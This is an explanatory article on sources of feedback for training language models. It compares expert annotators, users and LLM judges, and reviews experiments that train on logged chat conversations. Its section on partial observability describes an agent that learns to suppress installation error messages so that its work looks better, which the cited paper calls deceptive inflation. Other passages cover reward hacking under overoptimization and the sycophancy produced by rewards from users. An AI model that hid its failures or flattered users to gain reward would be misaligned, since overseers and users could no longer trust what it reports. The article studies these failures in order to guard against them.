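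*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls expert annotation "non-negotiable" for safety-critical evaluation, such as checking medical advice. But it adds that crowdsourcing with strict quality control is often the only feasible way to collect preferences on a large scale. It compares experts with hired crowd workers, who have neither the expert's knowledge nor the user's stake in the answer.

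Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in 2026 experiments that a user's complaint helps more when the user knows more. They damaged good answers to difficult requests, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. A language model then tried to repair each answer, with or without simulated user feedback. Of 400 damaged answers, the small model Qwen3-8B repaired 49.2% without feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, 65.9% when told what the problem was and 80.8% when told how to fix it. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3%, 89.7%, 92.8% and 95.6% under the same four conditions.

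A bare complaint thus gave both models about a third of the benefit of a full explanation, which is useful because complaining takes no expertise. But every simulated user in the experiment had noticed the damage. The case for experts is mainly about users who would have run the command and lost their accounts, or accepted the clause and never learned that it was void.

Expertise is also scarce. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes reserving experts for difficult cases and letting language models handle simpler annotation. As the title indicates, cases go to experts when the models disagree. The risk is that several models make the same mistake and agree, so the case never reaches an expert who would have caught it.

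The argument that users know too little to judge an assistant's answers doesn't apply when they use it to save time on work they understand. A manager may judge an email to her own staff better than any hired professional could.

### The case for needing neither

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that got its feedback from proof-checking software rather than from users. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with the software. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Physics World reports that Silver said more generally, in a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, that giving AI the knowledge humans already have leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

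*CAPE* (2025) makes an economic argument for automatic checks. A domain expert and an engineer spend two to five days writing a specification that a program can apply, at a cost of $2,000 to $4,000, and can reuse it for later models. For a new skill with 10,000 training examples, the paper estimates a total cost of $10,000 to $16,000, compared with $80,000 to $200,000 for methods that need people to annotate each example. It claims that annotation costs 5 to 20 times as much, but it gets this range by comparing the low estimate for each method with the high estimate for the other. Comparing low with low and high with high gives 8 and 12.5 times. These are the developers' estimates for their own method, and they apply only to qualities that can be specified precisely enough for a program to check. They also include an expert's time, so the method reduces the number of expert judgments without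 eliminating them.

LLM judges can grade answers that no program can check, but they miss some faults. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better of two revisions or call a tie. In each pair, the revision made with feedback had fixed the damage and the one made without feedback had not. Gemini chose the repaired answer in 80.9% of cases when the small model had written both revisions, but in only 54.6% when the stronger model had. On real conversations, the figures fell to 54% and 34%. The judge tended to miss faults that a model of similar ability couldn't fix without help, and changes in style easily affected its choices.

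The results from real conversations are less certain. The researchers used another automated check to decide which revisions had fixed the problem. It agreed well with human reviewers on the artificially damaged answers (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real ones (0.24). People checked samples from the other stages, but the researchers gave up on human comparisons of the revisions, partly because the topics required such broad expertise. Still, the results on damaged answers are a good reason to doubt that AI feedback can make human judgment unnecessary. An LLM judge is weakest where it lacks knowledge, which is also where a model of similar ability needs outside information.

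Silver and Sutton also keep a role for people. In the system they sketch, a user sets a goal such as learning Spanish, and the reward comes from her exam results. The system then uses her satisfaction to adjust how it chooses and combines such measurements. They hope a little human data will be enough to guide a great deal of learning that uses none.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

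Much of the dispute is about the kinds of mistakes each source makes. The worked examples from here on use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose that users must say which of two drafts is sound, and that each user is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a vote is more reliable than any one voter. The majority of three users is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 11 is right 75% of the time. For 101 users, the chance is

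$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98$$

This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, and it is the main reason to think that many careless judgments can replace a few careful ones. It takes about 40 such users to match an expert who is right 90% of the time. At the costs estimated earlier, 40 unaudited judgments at $1.33 each come to $53, more than the $39 that a laboratory might pay for one comparison by a lawyer. If each user were right 65% of the time, 17 would be enough, at a cost of $23. A small difference in users' accuracy can therefore determine which source is cheaper.

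In practice, 101 users each judge a response to their own request rather than voting on the same draft. A reward model pools their judgments by learning from all of them together. Their mistakes cancel out only to the extent that the requests are similar enough for the model to generalize from one to another.

Now suppose that the short draft of the clause is void but sounds confident, and that 60% of users prefer it for that reason. By the same arithmetic, the majority of 101 users is wrong about 98% of the time. The majority of 1,001 users is almost certain to be wrong, so collecting more votes makes the developer more confident in the wrong draft.

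A real log would contain both kinds of request. If users were right 60% of the time on four-fifths of requests, and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the wrong answer is more attractive, a majority vote of 101 users would choose correctly on about 79% of all requests. Adding more voters could raise this to at most 80%, because the majority would still be wrong on the remaining fifth. The developer could not identify those requests from the votes alone.

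Experts also share errors, and asking more experts does not correct an error they all make. Silver and Sutton point out that a model trained on expert answers about physics would have reasoned in theistic terms 1,000 years ago and in Newtonian terms 300 years ago. A source's errors matter less if a second source makes different ones, so a lawyer who checks a hundred clauses that users liked may add more than feedback from another hundred thousand users.

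### Who bothers to react

The voting examples assume that everyone votes. With a deployed assistant, most people say nothing, and those who react may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 80% of 1,000 users are satisfied, but only 1% of satisfied users press a button, compared with 4% of dissatisfied ones. The log then contains 8 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, and recorded approval is 50%. In general, if *s* is the share of satisfied users and *r* the rate at which each group reacts,

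$$\text{recorded approval}=\frac{s\,r_{\text{sat}}}{s\,r_{\text{sat}}+(1-s)\,r_{\text{dis}}}$$

With 10,000 users there would be 80 of each, so the figure would still be 50%. The larger sample reduces random variation around a figure that is 30 points too low.

This wouldn't harm training if the reaction rates were the same for every answer. An answer that satisfied 90% of users would record 69% approval, so the better answer would still score higher. But it can harm training when the answer affects who reacts. Suppose a flattering answer satisfies only 70% of users, but those users are three times as likely to press the button as users satisfied by other answers. It would record 64% approval and score higher than the answer that satisfied 80%.

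Implicit feedback has the same problem. Jin and colleagues studied a log with about 21 retries with feedback for every expression of approval, and no one can tell from this ratio how many people were satisfied. A developer could ask a random sample of users for a rating and estimate the reaction rates from their answers. If it knew that the rates were 1% for satisfied users and 4% for dissatisfied ones, it could divide the 8 thumbs-up by 0.01 and the 8 thumbs-down by 0.04 to recover the true counts of 800 and 200. Annotators who must grade every answer on a list don't create this error.

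### Adding the two rewards together

A developer that doesn't want to choose between experts and users can combine their scores. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 with experts and 0.5 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on users, the combined rewards are

$$R_{\text{honest}}=0.8(1-w)+0.5w=0.8-0.3w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}}=0.4(1-w)+0.9w=0.4+0.5w$$

The honest and flattering answers both score 0.65 at *w* = 0.5. At a weight of 0.4 the honest answer leads by 0.68 to 0.60, and at 0.6 the flattering one leads by 0.70 to 0.62. Training that simply maximizes the reward favours whichever answer scores higher, rather than blending them in proportion to the weights, so a small increase in *w* near 0.5 can switch the model's behaviour from honesty to flattery. Such a shift may have contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

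The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the switch more gradual. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β, the weight of the penalty. If the two answers start equally likely and β is 0.1, the share of honest answers falls from 69% to 31% as *w* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.02), the share falls from 98% to 2%.

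The switching point also depends on how far apart each group scores the two answers. In this example, the gap is 0.4 for both experts and users. If the experts' gap were only 0.1, the flattering answer would win once users had a weight of more than 0.2, so a developer could give experts most of the weight and still get a flattering model. The developer could instead reject any answer below a minimum expert score and use user scores only to choose among the rest. With a minimum of 0.6, the flattering answer would be rejected however much users liked it.

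### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Even a careful evaluator can misjudge work when they can't see all of it. Someone who asks ChatGPT to search the web, for example, may give its answer a thumbs-up without seeing the pages it used. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what a model learns from evaluators in this position.

In their model, an agent carries out a sequence of steps, *s*, whose true value is *G(s)*. The evaluator sees only an observation of it, *O(s)*, such as a log file. She forms a belief *B* about what might have happened and averages the value over those possibilities:

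$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

The evaluator then compares sequences according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using these estimates in place of the true values. Ordinary training treats her choices as if she had used the true values, so it rewards the agent for how good its work looks to her.

Their main example is an agent that installs software for a user and can suppress error messages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth +6, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6 because hidden failures are harder to fix. An agent that leaves errors visible averages 0.5, and one that hides them averages 0. But a log without any message could also mean that the agent never attempted the installation, which is worth 0. If the evaluator thinks the two explanations equally likely, she values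 such a log at −3. Hiding errors then appears to average 1.5, and training teaches the agent to do it. Leaving errors visible would appear better only if she were more than 83% sure that a log without any message meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate its work more. Suspicion can cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimate of its work but does worse work as a result. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much she has done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

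The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. It also assumes that her preferences are stable and that, apart from some random noise, she chooses rationally given her beliefs. Lang and colleagues consider the rationality assumption optimistic, so real evaluators may do worse. Because the proof already assumes unlimited comparisons, a larger dataset can't remove the problem.

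A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believed could sometimes correct for those beliefs. In the installation example, though, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The evaluator's choices therefore fit several sets of values, some of which would make hiding errors the best policy. When the researchers gave the training procedure the correct beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, and they attributed one of those three to luck.

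Experts and users both miss things that bear on the quality of the work, but they miss different things. A laboratory can pay an expert to read the full log, run the code or open the cited pages, which few users will do unpaid. But the user is the one who finds out if the software won't start the next morning. A developer therefore learns most when it can connect the expert's inspection with the user's later experience.

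### What happens when training pushes too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much a language model can be optimized against a reward model before reward hacking begins. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning in some runs and best-of-*n* sampling in others. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one.

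As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In these formulas, α describes how much the gold score gains at first and β how quickly the gain decays (this β isn't the weight of the penalty). For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2 in best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, fall to 0.8 when *d* is 4, and return to its starting value when *d* is 5. Picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a *d* of about 2.4. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

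They give two main reasons for the pattern. The first is noise. A high proxy score reflects both quality and luck, and if the two vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in quality. This slows the improvement but can't reverse it. The second is that the proxy has to score answers unlike those it learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping, and the gold score falls. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, when GPT-4 judges quality.

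Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but training four times on the same comparisons brought no gain. Gao and colleagues also calculated that if developers collected fresh labels and retrained the reward model between rounds of optimization, *k* rounds would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*, provided that α and β stayed the same from round to round. This favours user feedback, because users react every day to the current model's output, while a laboratory has to commission a new batch of expert labels for each round.

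The experiment leaves out the errors at the centre of the dispute about users and experts, because the gold model's labels contained no noise and its scores were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that real labels can differ from what people actually want. If users approved of void clauses, a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would show no over-optimization by this measure, even though the clauses were void. The researchers also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the formulas may not hold for stronger models.

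### Which errors more data cures

| Error | Effect of more data from the same source | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | Cures it | More careful judges |
| A reward model that fails on unfamiliar answers | Reduces it, especially if the new labels cover the new answers | Stopping optimization earlier |
| A mistake that most judges share | Makes the wrong result more certain | Judges with different knowledge, or a verifiable reward |
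| Selective response | Gives a more precise figure for the wrong quantity | Ratings from a random sample of users |
| Users and experts who want different things | None | A decision about whose view takes priority |
| Work that the judge can't see | None | Fuller inspection, or a report after the consequences are known |

Even where more data does help, the benefit shrinks quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much a model's true reward can improve after training on *M* comparisons:

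$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is how much possible answers vary in quality, *K* is how far training may move the model from its starting point, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a request. The proof treats training as a search for the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each further improvement takes far more draws than the last. If *K* isn't the constraint, and ignoring *p* and the constants, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

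Independent noise doesn't change this pattern, although more comparisons may be needed before it appears. The researchers tested it with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the formula still explained around 95% of the variation in the results. For their smallest reward model, a logarithm fit about as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the exact form remains uncertain. They haven't yet tested the formula on human judgments.

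An unaudited user pair costs $1.33 and a lawyer's comparison costs $39, so the price of 10,000 expert comparisons would buy about 300,000 user pairs. By the formula, the larger set would raise the achievable gain by roughly 17% if both kinds were equally informative. That advantage would disappear if users' shared mistakes reduced the larger gain by more than about 15%, which could easily happen in contract law, where many users can't recognize a void clause. Users share few misconceptions about the tone of an email, so the extra pairs would probably be worth having there.

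## Training experiments on logged and corrected conversations

The value of extra user pairs depends on how much a model can learn from what users write. Researchers have tested this by training models on public interaction logs. Most of the models improved, but in experiments with a suitable control, the users' feedback explained only a small part of the gain.

### Two public logs

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 language models. Liu and colleagues say the conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and choose the better answer. Many visitors come to test the models, so the conversations tend to be short and include odd or ill-defined tasks. Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot from 2023, generated the answers in 54% of the conversations.

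WildChat contains more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Its creators gave people free access in exchange for their logs, so its users may not resemble ordinary customers. Liu and colleagues consider the dataset closer to everyday needs, with longer conversations and more complex instructions.

WildChat and LMSYS both contain a lot of feedback, at least if feedback is defined broadly. Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations. From the fifth user message onwards, they found feedback in 85 of 86 messages in WildChat and 24 of 25 in LMSYS. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify WildChat messages, and counted 83% of those after the fifth turn as messages that retried an earlier request and included feedback.

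Some of these messages look more like new questions than feedback. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asks how that world's social classes see the practice. They count the second question as feedback on the first answer. They showed GPT-4o the two requests but not the answer between them, so the model couldn't check whether the user had any reason to be dissatisfied.

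### Learning from praise and complaints

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, to find feedback in a million conversations without reading them all themselves. They gave it a description of their five types of feedback and asked it to copy out every passage that fitted one of them. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, Mixtral marked 134 passages, and 58 of these matched the 101 that a person had found. The researchers thought many of the errors were debatable. When they left out the descriptions and asked only for passages that revealed how satisfied the user was, Mixtral returned 693 and none matched.

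The method extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from the whole LMSYS log, with about 15 complaints for every expression of praise. The researchers trained three pretrained models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. An annotator who didn't know which model had written which answer preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' answers in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons.

A pretrained model hasn't learned to hold a conversation, however, so almost any chat data should help it. To test this, the researchers trained the largest of the three models on the same number of random answers from the log. GPT-4 preferred this model to the original in 75% of comparisons, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. The difference was four and six points when measured with two reward models. Selecting praised answers therefore helped a little, and the rest of the improvement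 came from learning to chat. Further training that also used complaints as negative examples raised the 78% to 79%.

Liu and colleagues repeated this last kind of training on Vicuna-7B, which had already been trained as an assistant. They tested it on two benchmarks, with an LLM grading the answers. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written by people, and WildBench has 1,024 longer and harder requests from the same source as WildChat. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, from 6.09 to at most 6.15. Its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS and to 24.3 after training on WildChat.

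Praise was part of the problem. Besides the praise for jailbreaks mentioned earlier, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both logs. In LMSYS, these requests were also of lower quality, averaging 0.181 on a measure of seven properties such as specificity and complexity, compared with 0.311 for random requests. In WildChat, they scored slightly higher than random requests (0.331 against 0.314), so some users there were probably thanking the model for good work on a demanding task. A developer who trains on praise without checking what users were praising may still undo some of the model's safety training.

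Shi and colleagues built the WildFeedback dataset from WildChat, using a different method to identify dissatisfaction. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that GPT-4 used conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to derive rules for recognizing satisfaction. It then applied the rules to 88,920 conversations and found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. Shi and colleagues summarized what the dissatisfied users wanted, generated improved answers and paired these with the originals.

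By this count there are only 2.4 dissatisfied conversations for each satisfied one, whereas Mixtral detected 15 complaints for each expression of praise in LMSYS. The two counts use different logs and different definitions, and the definition a developer chooses largely determines how much training data a log appears to hold.

### Rewriting the answers that drew complaints

A complaint often shows what was wrong with an answer, and Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from this information. From each log, they took 20,000 conversations in which a user seemed to have complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request, one using only the request and one also using the original answer and the complaint. As a control, GPT-4o-mini answered 20,000 random requests from scratch. They then trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate each set of answers and had GPT-4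 grade the results.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests answered from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, requests with complaints, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, the same requests, using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
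| WildChat, random requests answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, requests with complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, the same requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Models trained on answers that used the complaint scored higher than the random control in three of four cases on MT-Bench, but lower in all four on WildBench. The largest gap was for Mistral trained on WildChat, which scored 31.8 with the complaints and 56.2 with random requests. Mistral still improved greatly on its starting score of −19.0, as it did with any set of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but Vicuna ended up below its starting score.

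Liu and colleagues suggest that the training taught the models to guess at requirements users hadn't stated. Suppose the web designer asks for a liability clause and then complains that the cap should equal her project fee. GPT-4o-mini writes a clause with that cap, and the model in training learns to produce it from her original request, which didn't mention the fee. Guessing what people probably want may help with short, vague questions. WildBench requests are about five times as long and state their requirements clearly, so a model that adds its own assumptions scores lower.

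Jin and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), gives the model a summary of the user's preferences along with the request. A language model writes this summary, called a persona, from the user's past messages, listing in up to five points how that person likes to be answered. The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrites the answers that drew complaints. Direct preference optimization teaches it to prefer each rewrite to the original, given the persona, so it learns from both the rejected and the preferred answer.

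To test the method, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 judge answers as a particular user would, using a persona drawn from that user's earlier conversations. Llama's answers beat the original ChatGPT answers in 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. A control model trained on rewrites made without the original answer or the complaint reached 46.3%, so 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain came from the feedback. The two trained models differed much less on two standard benchmarks. The model with feedback scored 35.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 51.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 34.7 and 50.0 for the control.

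Ten people also compared answers, 50 each, and preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of cases. They didn't compare it with the control, so this result reflects the whole training procedure and doesn't show how much users' complaints contributed.

RLHI also has a version for requests that users didn't follow up on. The model generates 64 answers to each request, the existing reward model Athene-RM-8B scores them using the user's persona, and the best and worst become a preference pair. This version reached 51.3% in o3's comparisons, compared with 47.9% without the persona. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it scored 77.9 with the persona and 77.0 without. Users didn't judge any of these answers, and their past messages only helped the reward model predict what they would like.

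To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers in WildChat with new ones from Llama. This weakens the connection to real feedback in both versions, because the users' complaints stayed in the data but were reactions to ChatGPT's original answers. In a given conversation, Llama might have made the same mistake, a different one, or none.

### Training without a better answer from elsewhere

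*DRIFT* uses an answer that dissatisfied a user as the rejected half of a preference pair. The model being trained writes a new answer, which becomes the preferred half, and the researchers repeat the process with fresh answers as the model improves. They use neither a stronger model to write the answers nor a reward model to choose between them. In the WildFeedback runs, this training raised the WildBench score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 48.7 to 51.7 and the 14-billion-parameter version's from 55.1 to 58.4.

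Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the model to prefer answers that had satisfied users over its own. After two rounds, the smaller model's WildBench score fell to 37.9. They attribute the drop to the fixed set of preferred answers, which doesn't improve along with the model. The age of the answers may also have mattered, since a ChatGPT answer that satisfied someone in 2023 could be worse than what a newer model writes unaided.

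What the complaints said contributed little to the gain in *DRIFT*. The model did almost as well when it wrote its new answers from the original requests alone. The researchers conclude that the real rejected answers produced the gain. But they got similar results when they ran the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. The smaller model reached 50.9 on WildBench and the larger one 59.3, so for one model the answers GPT-4 rejected were slightly less useful than those users rejected, and for the other they were slightly more useful.

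A further control would use logged answers that no user had complained about. If those worked equally well, the model would be learning to write less like an older chatbot rather than learning from users' complaints.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the smaller model's raw win rate rose by nearly nine points. After correction for the judge's preference for longer answers, the gain was only three points, from 39.7% to 42.7%. Most of those three points came from a warm-up before the main training, on 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user later became satisfied. These conversations supplied both responses in a preference pair, along with the same user's reaction to both.

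The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, introduced earlier, needs no second answer at all. Let *x* be the conversation so far, *y* the model's answer and *o* the user's next message. For the word or word fragment in position *i*, the method computes

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}$$

Here π is the probability the model assigns, and *y* with the subscript "<*i*" is the part of the answer before position *i*. The numerator is the probability when the model has read the user's reaction, and the denominator is the probability when it hasn't. Training makes words with a positive value more likely and words with a negative value less likely.

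The user who asked for YES or NO objected to the answer "YES, water is wet." In an illustration with invented numbers, the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60 before reading the objection and 0.06 after. The log-ratio is log 0.1, or −2.3, so training strongly discourages the comma. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.50 to 0.60, its log-ratio would be +0.18, and training would slightly encourage it. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

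The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 such exchanges from WildFeedback, which contains roughly 3% of WildChat's conversations. They then repeated the training on the same amount of data drawn at random from WildChat.

| Benchmark | Before training | After curated conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
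| Arena-Hard v2, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The curated conversations improved every score by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The random, unfiltered ones gave smaller gains on three benchmarks and slight losses on two. When the next message was unrelated to the answer, the log-ratios stayed close to zero, so that message had little effect on training.

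Results for other models varied. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on mathematics and code. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained little, but they allow a rough comparison with ordinary preference training. The version trained only on example answers scored 34.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and training on user conversations raised this to 35.2. The version that Olmo's developers had also trained on preference data started at 50.4. The two kinds of training surely used different amounts of data, but 50,000 exchanges with users were far from an adequate replacement for the developers' preference data.

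The method also adapts quickly to an individual user. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

This responsiveness helps with style but can put factual accuracy at risk. The researchers warn that the method can't distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to manipulate the model. It also can't distinguish a correct complaint from a mistaken one unless the model detects the mistake. If the web designer complains that the clause is too long and asks the assistant to drop the exceptions, training may lower the probability of the words that made the clause valid.

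### Noisy feedback or biased judges

Liu and colleagues attribute their mixed results to noise, and their data contain several kinds. GPT-4o-mini, which identified the feedback, was often wrong. On fully labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Some real feedback was misleading, such as the praise for unsafe answers, and some was right only for the person who gave it.

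In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the feedback was more useful than it had appeared, because LLM judges fail to recognize the improvements it brings. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, excluding those that seemed specific to one user. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B revised each criticized answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the complaint and judged whether each revision resolved it. Including the complaint raised the share of resolved cases from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

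The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between the two revisions without showing it the complaint. For the larger model, it preferred the revision made without feedback in 55% of cases and the one made with feedback in 33%, and called the rest ties. For the smaller model, the figures were 52% and 35%. A developer who relied on this comparison would conclude that user feedback made answers worse.

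The best evidence that the judge was at fault comes from answers the researchers had deliberately damaged, since they knew what the mistakes were. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the revision made with feedback repaired the damage. Gemini chose that revision in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the damage itself without feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where it needed feedback.

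Differences in style made this problem worse. Without feedback, models spent more of their revisions on tone, formatting and structure, while feedback directed them to facts, logic and missing content. To combine both kinds of revision, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash polish an answer and then correct it. The judge preferred this version to an answer that had only been polished once, but it preferred an answer polished twice to one polished and then corrected, by 57% to 29%. Among 123 cases in which only the corrected version had fixed the problem, the judge chose that version 34% of the time.

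The results on real conversations need more caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the complaint when it checked whether a revision had resolved it, and a model given a request will satisfy it more often than one that wasn't. Part of the rise from 70% to 89% therefore shows only that Gemini 3 Flash follows instructions. The later comparison hid the complaint, so the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other revision as an answer to the original question. The human check doesn't show which verdict was right, because people agreed poorly with the resolution measure on real conversations, and the comparison covered only 63 cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure an approximation on this data.

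Liu and colleagues' experiment helps to separate these effects, because they scored rewritten answers both with and without the complaint in the reward model's input. On LMSYS, the answer that used the complaint scored higher than one written from scratch only 19% of the time when the complaint was left out, and 48% of the time when it was included. On WildChat, the figure rose from 9% to 44%. Leaving out the complaint thus explains most of the apparent failure. But even when it was included, the answers that used the feedback did not score higher more often than those written from scratch. The reward model may have had the same bias toward polished answers that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, or the rewritten answers may have been no better.

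Judge bias also can't easily explain why training on feedback raised the GPT-4 judge's scores on MT-Bench but lowered the same judge's scores on WildBench. A bias that grows with difficulty would fit this pattern, since WildBench has harder questions, and so would Liu and colleagues' explanation that the models had learned to make unwarranted guesses.

Both sides are probably right about part of the problem. The experiments with damaged answers show that LLM judges undervalue corrections they couldn't have made themselves. But the feedback is also noisy, because fewer than half of the complaints in the 2026 experiments applied to everyone. As a rough estimate, about 48 of every 100 complaints would pass the filter, and for the larger model, feedback would turn a failed revision into a successful one in 19% of those, or about 9 complaints. For the smaller model, the figure would be about 13.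 At these rates, a million complaints would still contain tens of thousands of useful corrections, though the developer would have to find them.

Corrections that contain knowledge the model lacks are difficult to find with an automated judge. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that their reward model scored below the original answer, and filtered the answers further by length and score. Without this filtering, the gains from rewriting fell from 23.4 to 2.5 points on the user-based test and from 17.7 to 3.3 on standard benchmarks. But if reward models share the blind spot of LLM judges, the filtering also removed some of the corrections that contained knowledge the model lacked. A developer could check by asking experts to review a sample of the discarded rewrites.

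Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the revisions. They expect their findings to hold in training, but a correction can improve one answer without helping a model trained on it answer other questions.

### How much annotation remains

These methods reduce the need for new human labels, but they rely on other sources of judgment at almost every step.

| Method | Who wrote the preferred answers | What selected or scored the training data | What graded the trained model |
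|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024 | The models in the log | Mixtral-8x7B | One annotator, GPT-4 and two reward models |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
| Jin and colleagues | The model in training | GPT-4o and Athene-RM-8B | o3, GPT-4 Turbo and ten participants |
| Wang and colleagues | The model in training | GPT-4, using rules learned from users' ratings | LLM judges |
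| *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* | Nobody | GPT-4 for the curated set, nothing for the random one | LLM judges and automatic checks |

In most cases, the starting models had also been through post-training, so user feedback was improving assistants that already worked. Qwen3-8B could interpret a user's objection because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. The smaller Qwen model had mixed results, and the Olmo models gained only a little. The researchers think their method works best when a model already understands feedback well.

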